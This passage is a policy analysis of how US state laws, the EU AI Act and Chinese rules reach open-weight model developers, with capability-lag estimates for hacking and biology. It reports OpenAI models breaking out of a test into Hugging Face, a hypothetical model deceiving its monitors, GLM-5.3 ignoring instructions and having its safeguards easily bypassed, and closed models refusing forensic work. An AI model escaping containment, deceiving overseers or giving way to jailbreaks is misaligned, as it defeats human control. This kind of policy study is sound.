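The exemption became public less than two weeks after a large part of the technology industry lobbied against restrictions on open models. On July 24, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared a letter titled "Open Weights and American AI Leadership" with 25 signatories, including Microsoft and Meta. Within days the letter had 77, including OpenAI and Google. Anthropic and Amazon did not sign.

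The letter argues that open weights let more people take part in the AI economy, strengthen competition and keep customers from depending on a single supplier. It also argues for open weights on safety grounds, because defenders need the same powerful tools that attackers already have, and because closed systems can fail in ways that outside reviewers never see. A recent incident strengthened the safety argument. After OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face said it had used an open Chinese model to help contain the attack because leading American closed models had refused to process the forensic data.

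Many signatories have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips on which people run downloaded models, and Meta publishes weights of its own. Their argument about defenders is still serious, but it applies to a particular kind of use. It doesn't establish that defenders gain more than attackers when a company publishes a model with dangerous skills in biology, where a defence may take years to build. Anthropic also has a financial interest, because it sells closed models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never sought a ban on open weights and that models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good." He rejected the claim that openness reliably favours defenders, and asked for safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

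The two sides are closer on disclosure than on release. The letter asks Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" and to invest in shared evaluation methods. A duty to publish test results before releasing weights would restrict very little and give both sides better evidence.

They disagree partly about what to compare an open model with. A 2023 policy brief led by Rishi Bommasani, who later co-wrote the California Report, argued that governments should look at marginal risk, the danger an open release adds to what closed models and older tools such as web search already make possible. SB 53 adopts only half of this idea. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can find in a similar form from "a source other than a foundation model." Alder can discount what a search engine would reveal, but it can't discount an answer merely because another open-weight model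 already gives it. This keeps developers from excusing each new release by pointing to the last one, but a risk assessment may then overstate how much difference a single release makes.

### Duties on hosts

If Alder can't see how people use Fir's version and Fir has no duty to disclose, legislators could require disclosure from Hazel. None of these three laws clearly does so now. The European Commission says that when a developer uploads a model to somebody else's repository, the developer is the provider. In New York, only large frontier developers have to file an ownership statement, so the state's loosely drafted fine for operating a large frontier model without one probably doesn't apply to a cloud company.

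SB 1047 offers a partial precedent. It would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model, keep records for seven years and be able to shut the training down. The rule would have applied to clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, Fir's training run would take one minute, so a rule designed to find people training frontier models would not have covered Fir. Duties aimed at derivatives would have to apply where people share or run models.

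Hosts differ in how much they can see of a model's use. A repository such as Hugging Face stores weights for download and learns little about how they are used afterwards. It could reasonably require uploaders to name the original model, say in general terms what they changed and link to the original developer's release report. This would take little effort and help the hospital find the right report. The repository couldn't verify every description, and requiring it to test every upload for dangerous capabilities would be unreasonable.

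A company like Hazel runs the model on its own machines, so it is in a better position to notice misuse. Legislators could give large hosts the same incident-reporting duty as frontier developers for the models they run, and also require them to tell the original developer. Customers could fairly object if this meant that Hazel read everything they typed. Legislators could meet much of that objection by requiring reports only of incidents that a host discovers, as California already does for developers. They could also exempt small hosts, since a few large ones would probably account for most commercial use.

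Neither duty would stop a determined attacker. The weights of Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and an attacker can avoid a host's rules by running a copy privately or renting machines from a company without such rules. Host duties would work best on firms like Fir, which mean no harm and would describe their changes if asked. To guard against people who do mean harm, a disclosure that Alder could make before it publishes the weights would be more useful, because Alder could still decide to withhold them.

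## Do the laws reach developers abroad?

A law requiring companies to disclose test results before they publish weights works only if the companies have to obey it. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, and such a law could fail to reach their developers in three ways. It might not apply outside its own territory. It might apply to foreign companies but exempt those whose training runs or revenue are too small. Or it might fully cover a company that ignores it because officials can't punish the company.

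### Where a model has to be

The New York State Senate's amended act applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. A Beijing company that sells access to a customer in Manhattan has deployed its model in New York. The word "operating", which the act doesn't define, seems to cover more. If a New York bank downloads a model and runs it on its own servers, the model is operating in the state even though the developer has never dealt with the bank. The duties would still fall on the developer, because companies that only use or host other people's models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

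California's law has no territorial clause, although A&O Shearman describes it as applying to developers that train models in California. Read literally, it covers a laboratory in Hangzhou that has no connection with the state. Courts are unlikely to apply it that broadly, because they usually presume that a state's laws don't govern conduct entirely outside the state. The dormant Commerce Clause, a US constitutional doctrine, also limits how much a state may burden interstate and foreign trade. MultiState suggests that New York's express limit could help its law survive a challenge on that ground, so California's broader wording may be easier to attack.

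The European rules apply to providers that place a model on the EU market, expressly including companies established outside the Union. The European Commission considers a model placed on the market when it first becomes available there by any route, including downloads, cloud services and paid access over the internet. Its guideline for a general-purpose model is 10^23 training operations, a thousandth of the threshold in the American state laws, so the developers of nearly every well-known Chinese language model have at least the basic duties. Providers have more time to bring older models into compliance. Moonshot, for example, has until August 2027 for the original Kimi K2, which it released in July 2025, just before the rules began to apply.

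A developer might post its weights on a public site while having no office, customers or income in America or Europe. The European Commission would still consider the model placed on the market, because a download is enough. The release would also fit New York's definition of deployment, since anyone in the state can copy the files. But an American court can hear a case only if the defendant has a sufficient link to the state, and a free file that anyone in the world can download is a weak link compared with paid accounts held by New Yorkers. The developer could therefore be covered by New York's act and still be very hard to sue there.

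### Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot

Alibaba easily passes the $500 million revenue test, because income from its online shops and cloud business counts. Only training compute could keep it out of the upper tier. It has released most of its Qwen models with open weights but keeps one of the strongest, Qwen 3 Max, closed (Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*). Alibaba does not appear to have published that model's training compute. If Alibaba trained it on 33 trillion tokens, the number DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, the model would need about 500 billion active parameters to reach 10^26 operations, nearly five times as many as Kimi K3 has. That seems unlikely for a model trained in 2025. But Alibaba would meet California's definition of a large frontier developer as soon as it began a training run of that size.

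DeepSeek is below the state laws' threshold whatever its revenue, since training V4-Pro took about a tenth of the necessary compute. The company is private and publishes no accounts. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) values DeepSeek at around $74 billion, but a valuation is a poor guide to last year's sales. If DeepSeek later trains a larger model, its ownership could decide its tier. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also founded the hedge fund High-Flyer. If he controls both, they are affiliates under the state laws and the fund's revenue counts toward DeepSeek's total.

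Moonshot's revenue is better documented. Its annual recurring revenue, meaning current sales projected over a full year, rose from $200 million in April 2026 (*China's Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough*, 2026) to $300 million in June (Stanciuc, 2026, *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months*). The revenue test in the state laws uses actual sales in the previous calendar year, which will be lower. The recurring revenue figures imply that monthly sales grew from about $17 million to $25 million, or 22% a month. If they grew at that rate all year, 2026 revenue would be about $420 million, which is below the threshold, though demand for Kimi K3 may have pushed it higher. Annualized sales would reach about $1 billion by December, so Moonshot would probably exceed the threshold in January 2028, when the test would use 2027 sales.

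Alibaba's investment in Moonshot would matter sooner if it gave Alibaba control, because control is what makes two companies affiliates. Neither California nor New York defines control further, so a minority shareholder might have it if it could appoint most of the board. China Money Network lists Alibaba among several large investors, including Tencent, China Mobile and the venture firm HSG, with no sign that any one of them runs the company. Moonshot is therefore probably not Alibaba's affiliate, though the prospectus for its planned Hong Kong listing should make this clearer. Even if it were, Alibaba's revenue would only get Moonshot past the revenue test, and Kimi K3 would still be below the compute threshold.

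| Developer | More than $500 million in revenue? | Training compute | Main state duties | EU upper tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Yes | Unpublished for Qwen 3 Max | None unless a model passes 10^26 | Depends on compute or designation |
| DeepSeek | Unknown; High-Flyer's revenue may count | About 9.7 × 10^24 for V4-Pro, before reinforcement learning | None | Borderline |
| Moonshot | Probably not in 2026 | About 2 × 10^25 for Kimi K3, if it used 33 trillion tokens | Probably none | Probably |

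So for now these companies probably have no obligations under the state laws, because of the compute threshold rather than their location. A state that wanted reports from them would have to lower the threshold before a broader territorial clause would have any effect.

### Making a foreign company comply

If one of them crossed the state thresholds, officials would have little leverage over it. The attorneys general of California and New York can sue a large frontier developer for a penalty, but neither law lets them take a model off the market. A state that won a penalty against a company with no American assets would have nothing to collect, and courts generally don't enforce a foreign government's fines. The penalties are also small. China Money Network reports that a funding round in progress in September valued Moonshot at $50 billion. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per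 violation is 0.002% of that.

A state would have more leverage over Moonshot if the company did business in America. In September Moonshot was discussing revenue-sharing agreements with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which would host Kimi for their customers. A court could reach money that an American cloud company owed Moonshot, and the cloud companies might not want a supplier that openly ignored state law. But Moonshot was moving its legal home from an offshore jurisdiction to mainland China, as regulators required for the listing. The move will make it harder for foreign courts to reach the parent company.

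New York's ownership statement has an odd gap for publicly traded companies. A private company in the upper tier must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did in the previous five years, but a publicly traded one must name only owners of 50% or more. If Moonshot someday had to file, it would probably have to name its main backers before its listing, but might not have to name anyone afterwards.

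The European Commission has much stronger powers, available since August 2, 2026. Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the Commission's AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and require the provider to reduce a risk. Under the AI Act, a provider that refuses to provide information or access faces the same maximum fine as one that breaks the main duties. As a last resort, the Commission can restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

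The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) calls technical discussions with providers the Commission's "first tool of choice". According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman publicly mentioned model recalls on September 11, though in answer to a question about OpenAI's agents.

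These powers would work well against Moonshot's paid service but less well against its weights. The Commission could order the company to stop offering Kimi K3 in Europe, and European businesses would probably drop it, but people who had already downloaded the model could keep using it. The duty to appoint a representative in the Union gives officials someone nearby to contact. A company willing to give up the European market could ignore both the order and the duty.

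The AI Office also has to choose its targets. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the office had 34 people in its compliance team and 38 in its safety team in July. Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. This is sensible, but it would mean scrutinizing American companies first. But the Commission has said it will send more information requests to providers that haven't signed its voluntary Code of Practice, and neither Christoph nor Soares names a Chinese company among the signatories.

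Complaints could help the office notice developers it isn't watching. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes new channels for the public, whistleblowers and companies that build products on somebody else's model. A German firm that built its product on Kimi K3, for example, could complain that Moonshot's documentation was inadequate. The firm would know more about the gaps than an official in Brussels and would have a commercial reason to want them filled.

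### What China asks for instead

Chinese developers report to their own government. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm before it opens to the Chinese public. By April 2025, 346 services had filed with the Cyberspace Administration of China, according to *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (Hogue-Spears, 2026).

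These rules cover services, not models. They exclude research and internal tools, so a company could apparently train a model, use it privately and publish the weights without filing anything, as long as it didn't also run a public service in China. The assessment deals mostly with a service's output, including political content, and not with whether the model could help somebody build a weapon. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a separate document from September 2025, discusses loss of control and recommends "circuit breakers" under human authority, but it isn't binding.

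Hogue-Spears argues that Chinese officials could add tests of cyber and autonomous capabilities to the existing filing without passing a new law, and praises the system because companies can read the requirements and plan for them. That helps the companies, but it doesn't let anyone else see what they filed. California also keeps some of its reports confidential, but it requires large developers to publish a framework and summaries of their risk assessments. A Chinese developer can satisfy its own government without publishing anything for foreign users, hospitals and governments to read.

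In 2026 there were signs that Beijing might treat the most capable open-weight models differently. At a May roundtable held by a branch of the Supreme People's Court, the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed sorting open-source technology into tiers. Developers would register basic technology with the government. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls, and technology that bears on national security would in principle stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to bar developers from publishing weights that could help people make biological or chemical weapons or find software vulnerabilities. Cheung and Wang report that by late July a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV was explaining the idea of tiers to a general audience.

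The Ministry of Commerce had also met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) about limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones. According to Cheung and Wang, officials raised the possibility of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offence. None of this was law as of mid-August.

Beijing has strong reasons to move slowly. Liang told investors in May that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States. Open weights let developers around the world improve Chinese models and give Chinese chipmakers something to design for. President Xi Jinping told a conference in July to "encourage open-source" (The Wire China, 2026), though he also called there for monitoring systems to keep AI under human control. An engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little, because few people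 have enough computing power to run the largest models at a scale that would threaten China. This argument is stronger for large cyber campaigns than for biological weapons, because an attacker developing a biological weapon might need only one rented cluster for a few weeks.

Tiered rules would both help and hurt people outside China. They could stop Chinese companies from publishing the most dangerous weights, which no American or European disclosure law can do. But the security assessments would go to Chinese officials, and outsiders would lose the chance to examine the top-tier models.

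### What Chinese developers publish anyway

DeepSeek's technical report on V4 gives the number of active parameters and training tokens, so anyone can estimate the model's training compute. Leading American companies often publish less about how they train their models. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2.5 and a research paper in early 2026, but the European Open Source AI Index found no training code and no weights for the underlying base model.

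Publications like these are written for engineers who want to use or copy the methods. The publications can also help regulators decide whether a model is near a threshold, and independent researchers can test the weights. But the publications don't cover the matters central to SB 53, such as which catastrophic risks the company looked for, what it found, and what result would have made it delay the release.

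Kimi K2.5 shows how a capable model can avoid every rule that would have forced those answers. Moonshot made it by continuing to train Kimi K2. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* says that this used about 15 trillion more tokens, and the model card lists 32 billion active parameters. The extra training therefore took about

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 2.9 × 10^24 operations.

Adding the 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP for Kimi K2 brings the total to 5.9 × 10^24, not counting reinforcement learning. That is about 60% of the EU threshold and 6% of the state threshold. Moonshot released K2.5 without a safety evaluation, and outsiders later published one, *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5*.

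### Testing from outside

If a foreign developer won't say what its model can do, others can try to find out by testing it. Open weights make this easier, partly because the developer can't quietly change the model during testing.

The US government has done this with an earlier Moonshot model. In November 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tested Kimi K2 Thinking on eight benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics, and compared the results with those of American models and earlier DeepSeek models. Some of the scores follow, as percentages of tasks solved.

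| Benchmark | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 | gpt-oss (OpenAI, open-weight) | GPT-5 (OpenAI, closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (exploiting known software flaws) | 50.5 | 36.7 | 42.2 | 65.6 |
| Cybench (hacking competition problems) | 40.0 | 40.0 | 49.5 | 73.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 56.2 | 54.8 | 42.6 | 63.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | 83.8 | 79.3 | 71.2 | 86.9 |
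| SMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 93.1 | 86.2 | 82.3 | 91.8 |

CAISI concluded that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release and an advance for open-weight models, but still behind the leading American models in hacking and software work. The advance was uneven, since on Cybench the model only equalled DeepSeek V3.1 and did worse than gpt-oss. CAISI also measured political censorship by checking how often its answers agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points, which they did about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English.

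CAISI's evaluation was a useful comparison of abilities, but it covered only part of what a catastrophic-risk assessment should. The hacking tests bear directly on one of the dangers SB 53 covers. A high score on science questions doesn't show whether a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen. The published results don't cover biological weapons, how well the model refuses dangerous requests, or whether it deceives the people supervising it. CAISI published them on December 12, five weeks after Moonshot released the weights, so a bad result could only have warned people.

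Testers can sometimes work faster. British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) four days before Moonshot released the weights. They could do this because Moonshot had first offered the model as a hosted service, though the way it was hosted limited which tests they could run. A gap of a few weeks between the hosted release and the weights would give outsiders time for a fuller assessment. Moonshot chose to leave eleven days, and no American law required it to leave any gap.

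How testers run a model can matter as much as which questions they ask. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared two setups. Moonshot's hosted version had reasoning turned on and a filter for harmful requests. The official weights, run on another company's servers, had reasoning turned off and no filter. Testing both is a good idea, but because the reasoning setting and the filter changed together, the comparison alone couldn't show which one caused any difference in behavior.

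Better tests would fix some of these problems. Others would remain however good the tests were, because the missing information isn't in the weights.

Outside testers can't learn how a company uses its models internally. If Alibaba gave an unreleased model wide access to company systems, or used it to automate research, testing the public version of Qwen wouldn't show how well staff supervised the unreleased model. Outsiders also can't test a model they don't know exists. The Ministry of Commerce's interest in unreleased models suggests that Chinese companies have some worth discussing.

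Incidents are just as hard to detect from outside. A laboratory might discover that a model had deceived its monitors during training, fix the behaviour and release a version that passed every outside test. Thieves might also steal its weights. Even in Europe, officials depend heavily on companies to learn of such incidents. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI models' intrusion into Hugging Face from a company blog post.

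Outside testing is therefore a fair substitute for the part of a release report that describes what a model can do, but a poor one for the rest. Governments could still get much more from it by funding a standard set of biological, cyber and loss-of-control tests for every leading open-weight model from any country, and publishing the results except where the details would help an attacker. SB 53 probably won't apply to the next Kimi model, so these tests would give the public better evidence about it than the law will.

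### Market access, sanctions and agreements

A state could put pressure on foreign developers most directly through market access, by forbidding large cloud companies to sell a highly capable model unless its developer had published a safety report. New York has no such condition now, since hosts don't count as frontier developers. Moonshot's talks with the three American cloud companies suggest that it wants their customers, and publishing a report would cost it far less than losing access to them. The condition should apply to models from any country, because the problem is the missing information. According to Cheung and Wang, the debate in Washington had turned by July toward banning open-weight models by country of origin or labelling them with it. A hospital couldn't learn from such a label what its model was able to do.

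This pressure works only on companies that want to sell through large hosts, so a developer that just wants its weights to spread can refuse the condition. If the condition were too demanding, the cloud companies would stop offering the model while private users kept downloading it. Officials would then lose both the report and a host that might notice misuse.

Sanctions would be a worse way to get information. American officials have raised them as a way to punish Moonshot for allegedly copying Anthropic's model. If sanctions cut Moonshot off from American companies, they would end the hosting deals that give it a reason to cooperate. They might discourage other companies from copying models, but a sanctioned developer has little reason to publish its test results for the country that sanctioned it.

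Export controls don't fill the gap either. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, and the company suspended both worldwide because it couldn't check users' nationality. The restriction lasted 18 days. The US government can therefore stop an American service almost immediately, but Cheung and Wang conclude that it has no legal tool for controlling published weights. A January 2025 rule would have required licences to export advanced closed weights, but it didn't cover published ones, and the government rescinded it before it took effect.

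An international agreement could in principle cover internal use, unreleased models and incidents, because the Chinese government can demand that information from its own companies. The obstacles are political. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Finland and Norway are leading an initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety, which 20 other countries have signed and the EU supports. The Trump administration, however, opposes international regulation. China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in July with 29 founding members, but its stated purpose is to help developing countries get access to AI, not to inspect laboratories.

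A smaller agreement would be easier to reach than one that creates a monitoring body. Governments could promise to tell one another about serious incidents and to run the same few tests before their companies publish the weights of a highly capable model. China would not have to reveal how its companies train models, and the United States would not have to accept an international regulator. Each side would still have to trust reports it couldn't fully check, but for open-weight models, either government could download the weights, repeat the tests and check the results the other reported.

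## How quickly does dangerous capability spread beyond the covered developers?

Once a government can download an open-weight model and test it, anyone who wants to misuse the model can download it too. Defenders get an earlier warning when a leading closed model first shows the same capability. The time it then takes for the capability to appear in an open-weight model is the capability lag, which most estimates from 2026 put between two and seven months.

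The lag measured for open-weight models is only a rough guide to how fast a capability reaches uncovered developers. Researchers measure these models because they can obtain them. A closed laboratory like Elm, the hypothetical investor-funded company, might reach the same capability sooner, have few obligations under the state laws and never appear in the figures.

### The lag in hacking skills

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The paper used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. Eighteen needed technical skill but little security experience, 25 suited an apprentice, 19 suited a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and eight needed an expert. Each model had five attempts at each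 task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights in June. It did about as well on these tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

In the other test, "The Last Ones", a model has to carry out a complete attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. It starts with access to the network and has to work through 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for eleven steps and then stalled, getting about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older.

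Together the two tests gave a lag of 4 to 7 months. AISI's internal tests had found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The network result is the weaker evidence, because AISI has few such networks and a stalled run doesn't show whether the model lacked a hacking skill or lost track of a long task. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, thinks the result fits a wider pattern in which open-weight models seem superficially strong but generalize less well (*Import AI 465*). AISI also made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

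In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) produced a similar figure using a cybersecurity-focused version of Epoch's capability index. The best open-weight model by then, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

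AISI and Epoch measure the lag from different dates, so their estimates don't show that it has grown since July. AISI counts back from the day an open-weight model came out, while Epoch counted back from mid-October, about seven weeks after the weights of GLM-5.3 were released. Counting from that release gives a lag of roughly four to six months, which is within AISI's range.

### Why general estimates differ

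The shortest recent estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones is about three months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index of general capability to find, for each open-weight model, the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 64 days earlier. By December 3 the lag was 93 days, because nobody had released a better open-weight model in the 29 days since. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day and drops when someone releases a stronger open-weight model, so two correct estimates made a month apart can differ by a month.

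The choice of developer makes as much difference. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on the same date. Ergo also probably falls below the state compute threshold, even though Amazon's revenue is far above $500 million. Raschka lists it with 55 billion active parameters. To reach 10^26 operations, Amazon would have had to train it on about 300 trillion tokens, nine times as many as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro.

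Other researchers have measured the lag by the length of task a model can complete. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trends to data from METR, which times how long skilled people need for a task and then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla got a lag of 4.4 months. If the length of task that closed models can manage doubles every 5.5 months, as Mozilla estimates, the best closed models can handle tasks

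2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long as the best open ones can. Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source software, also finds a shorter doubling time for open models, 3.9 months. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. I would not put much weight on that, since a small error in either rate changes the answer a great deal.

Public tests tend to make open models' lag look shorter, because developers can tune their models to questions they have seen. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post comparing 17 benchmarks, finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Poorly configured hosting can instead make an open-weight model look worse than it is.

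| Source | What it compares | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 70 narrow cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months at release |
| AISI | Attack on a simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months at release |
| Barry | Cyber capability index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months in October; about 4 to 6 at release |
| Epoch AI | General capability index | Best available since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
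| Mozilla | Length of task | Fitted trend | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | General capability index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release; 93 days on December 3 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 17 benchmarks | Several | 4 to 6 months (public tests); 8 to 10 (private tests) |

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this open-weight model was less far behind in hacking than in overall ability, the reverse of what the table might suggest. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, while its hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months older. A general estimate of the lag can therefore be too high or too low for a particular danger.

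All these figures concern the largest open-weight models, which need expensive servers. Capability takes longer to reach hardware that individuals own. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models able to run on consumer graphics chips matched frontier models from a year or less earlier.

### The Kimi K3 assessment

Kimi K3 was close to the frontier in general capability but a long way behind in hacking. By Raschka's method, it was 95 days behind the frontier overall when Moonshot published its weights in July 2026. In their joint assessment, UK AISI and CAISI tested its hacking ability on The Last Ones and on ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University.

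ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets toward turning each one into a working attack. The last and most serious stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take control of the target. The table gives the joint results. The American score on ExploitBench comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

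| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Arbitrary code execution, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. Four publicly released closed models had already done so, and the best two succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself if somebody directed it to and gave it initial access.

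A one-in-ten success rate would be enough for a patient attacker, because if attempts were independent, 22 of them would give about a 90% chance of at least one success. But real networks are harder to attack than The Last Ones, which has no human defenders or defensive software, doesn't penalize a model for setting off alerts, and was built to have a route through it.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out attacks. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, which the public can't do. The table therefore shows what each model can do, which may be very different from what an attacker can get it to do. Someone who can't get past the safeguards on a leading American model may get more help from Kimi K3, despite its lower scores.

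The samples were small, and all 41 flaws were in a single piece of software. At 95% confidence, 0 successes out of 41 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7% on similar tasks, and 1 out of 10 is compatible with a rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The two institutes based their estimate of the model's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone.

The Decoder suggests that distillation explains the uneven results. The White House alleges that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude's answers. If it did, it would have collected few examples of advanced hacking, because Anthropic's filters block such requests. This explanation is plausible, but the allegation is unproven, and a simpler explanation is that Moonshot concentrated on other skills.

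### GLM-5.3 and the Firefox attacks

Kimi K3 was the best open-weight model for hacking only briefly. On August 14, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company warned that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

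Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular tested the model on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios. GLM-5.3 completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions.

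The two-week delay doesn't seem to have produced strong safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) bypassed the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but researchers at Epoch AI had a similar experience. GLM-5.3 never refused the Epoch AI researchers, who presented their work as a security exercise but otherwise behaved like real attackers.

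Epoch's experiment with GLM-5.3 is the clearest demonstration so far of an open-weight model attacking software in everyday use. When Mozilla fixes a security flaw in the Firefox browser, the corrected code becomes public before most users receive the update. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the model only the information available on the day of each Firefox release and up to 48 hours to develop an attack. It succeeded against all six versions released between September 17 and October 26, once in 12 hours. Each attack ran from a web page that would have copied a file from the computer of anyone who opened it in Firefox, without any clicks.

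Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, excluding most of the preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work in total, including building a realistic test environment. Against the newest versions, GLM-5.3 also relied on a second, previously unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on October 27, which should make similar attacks harder. They spent about the same amount on Chrome and failed, although a stronger model or better instructions might have succeeded.

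### Biology

The hacking results can't show how fast help with biological weapons is spreading. AISI says not to draw conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber tests. A model can run attack code, see it fail and try again within seconds, whereas somebody trying to grow a virus has to carry out physical steps correctly, and each failure may delay them by days.

A randomized trial published in February 2026 provides some direct evidence about that physical work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues studied 153 novices in a real laboratory and found that help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. This is better evidence about practical danger than a model's exam score, because a novice may understand a written answer and still fail at the bench. But a trial of this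 size can easily miss a modest benefit, and a trial of novices provides little evidence about how much a model helps a trained biologist.

The models in the trial are also old now. CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, a December 2025 model, implies that by June 2026 anyone could download a model probably more capable in general than those the novices used. It is unclear whether it was also more useful in a laboratory.

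There is limited newer evidence on open-weight models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI in which the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks, but these were "dual-use", meaning the knowledge also has legitimate uses, so answering them doesn't prove that the model would help somebody build a weapon.

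Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial in which novices used an open-weight model from 2026. I think biological knowledge probably reaches open-weight models within months, as other knowledge does, but how much practical help open-weight or closed models give remains uncertain. A trial like Hong and colleagues' that used the best current open-weight model, with its safeguards removed, would be more useful than another set of exam questions.

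### What attackers have done so far

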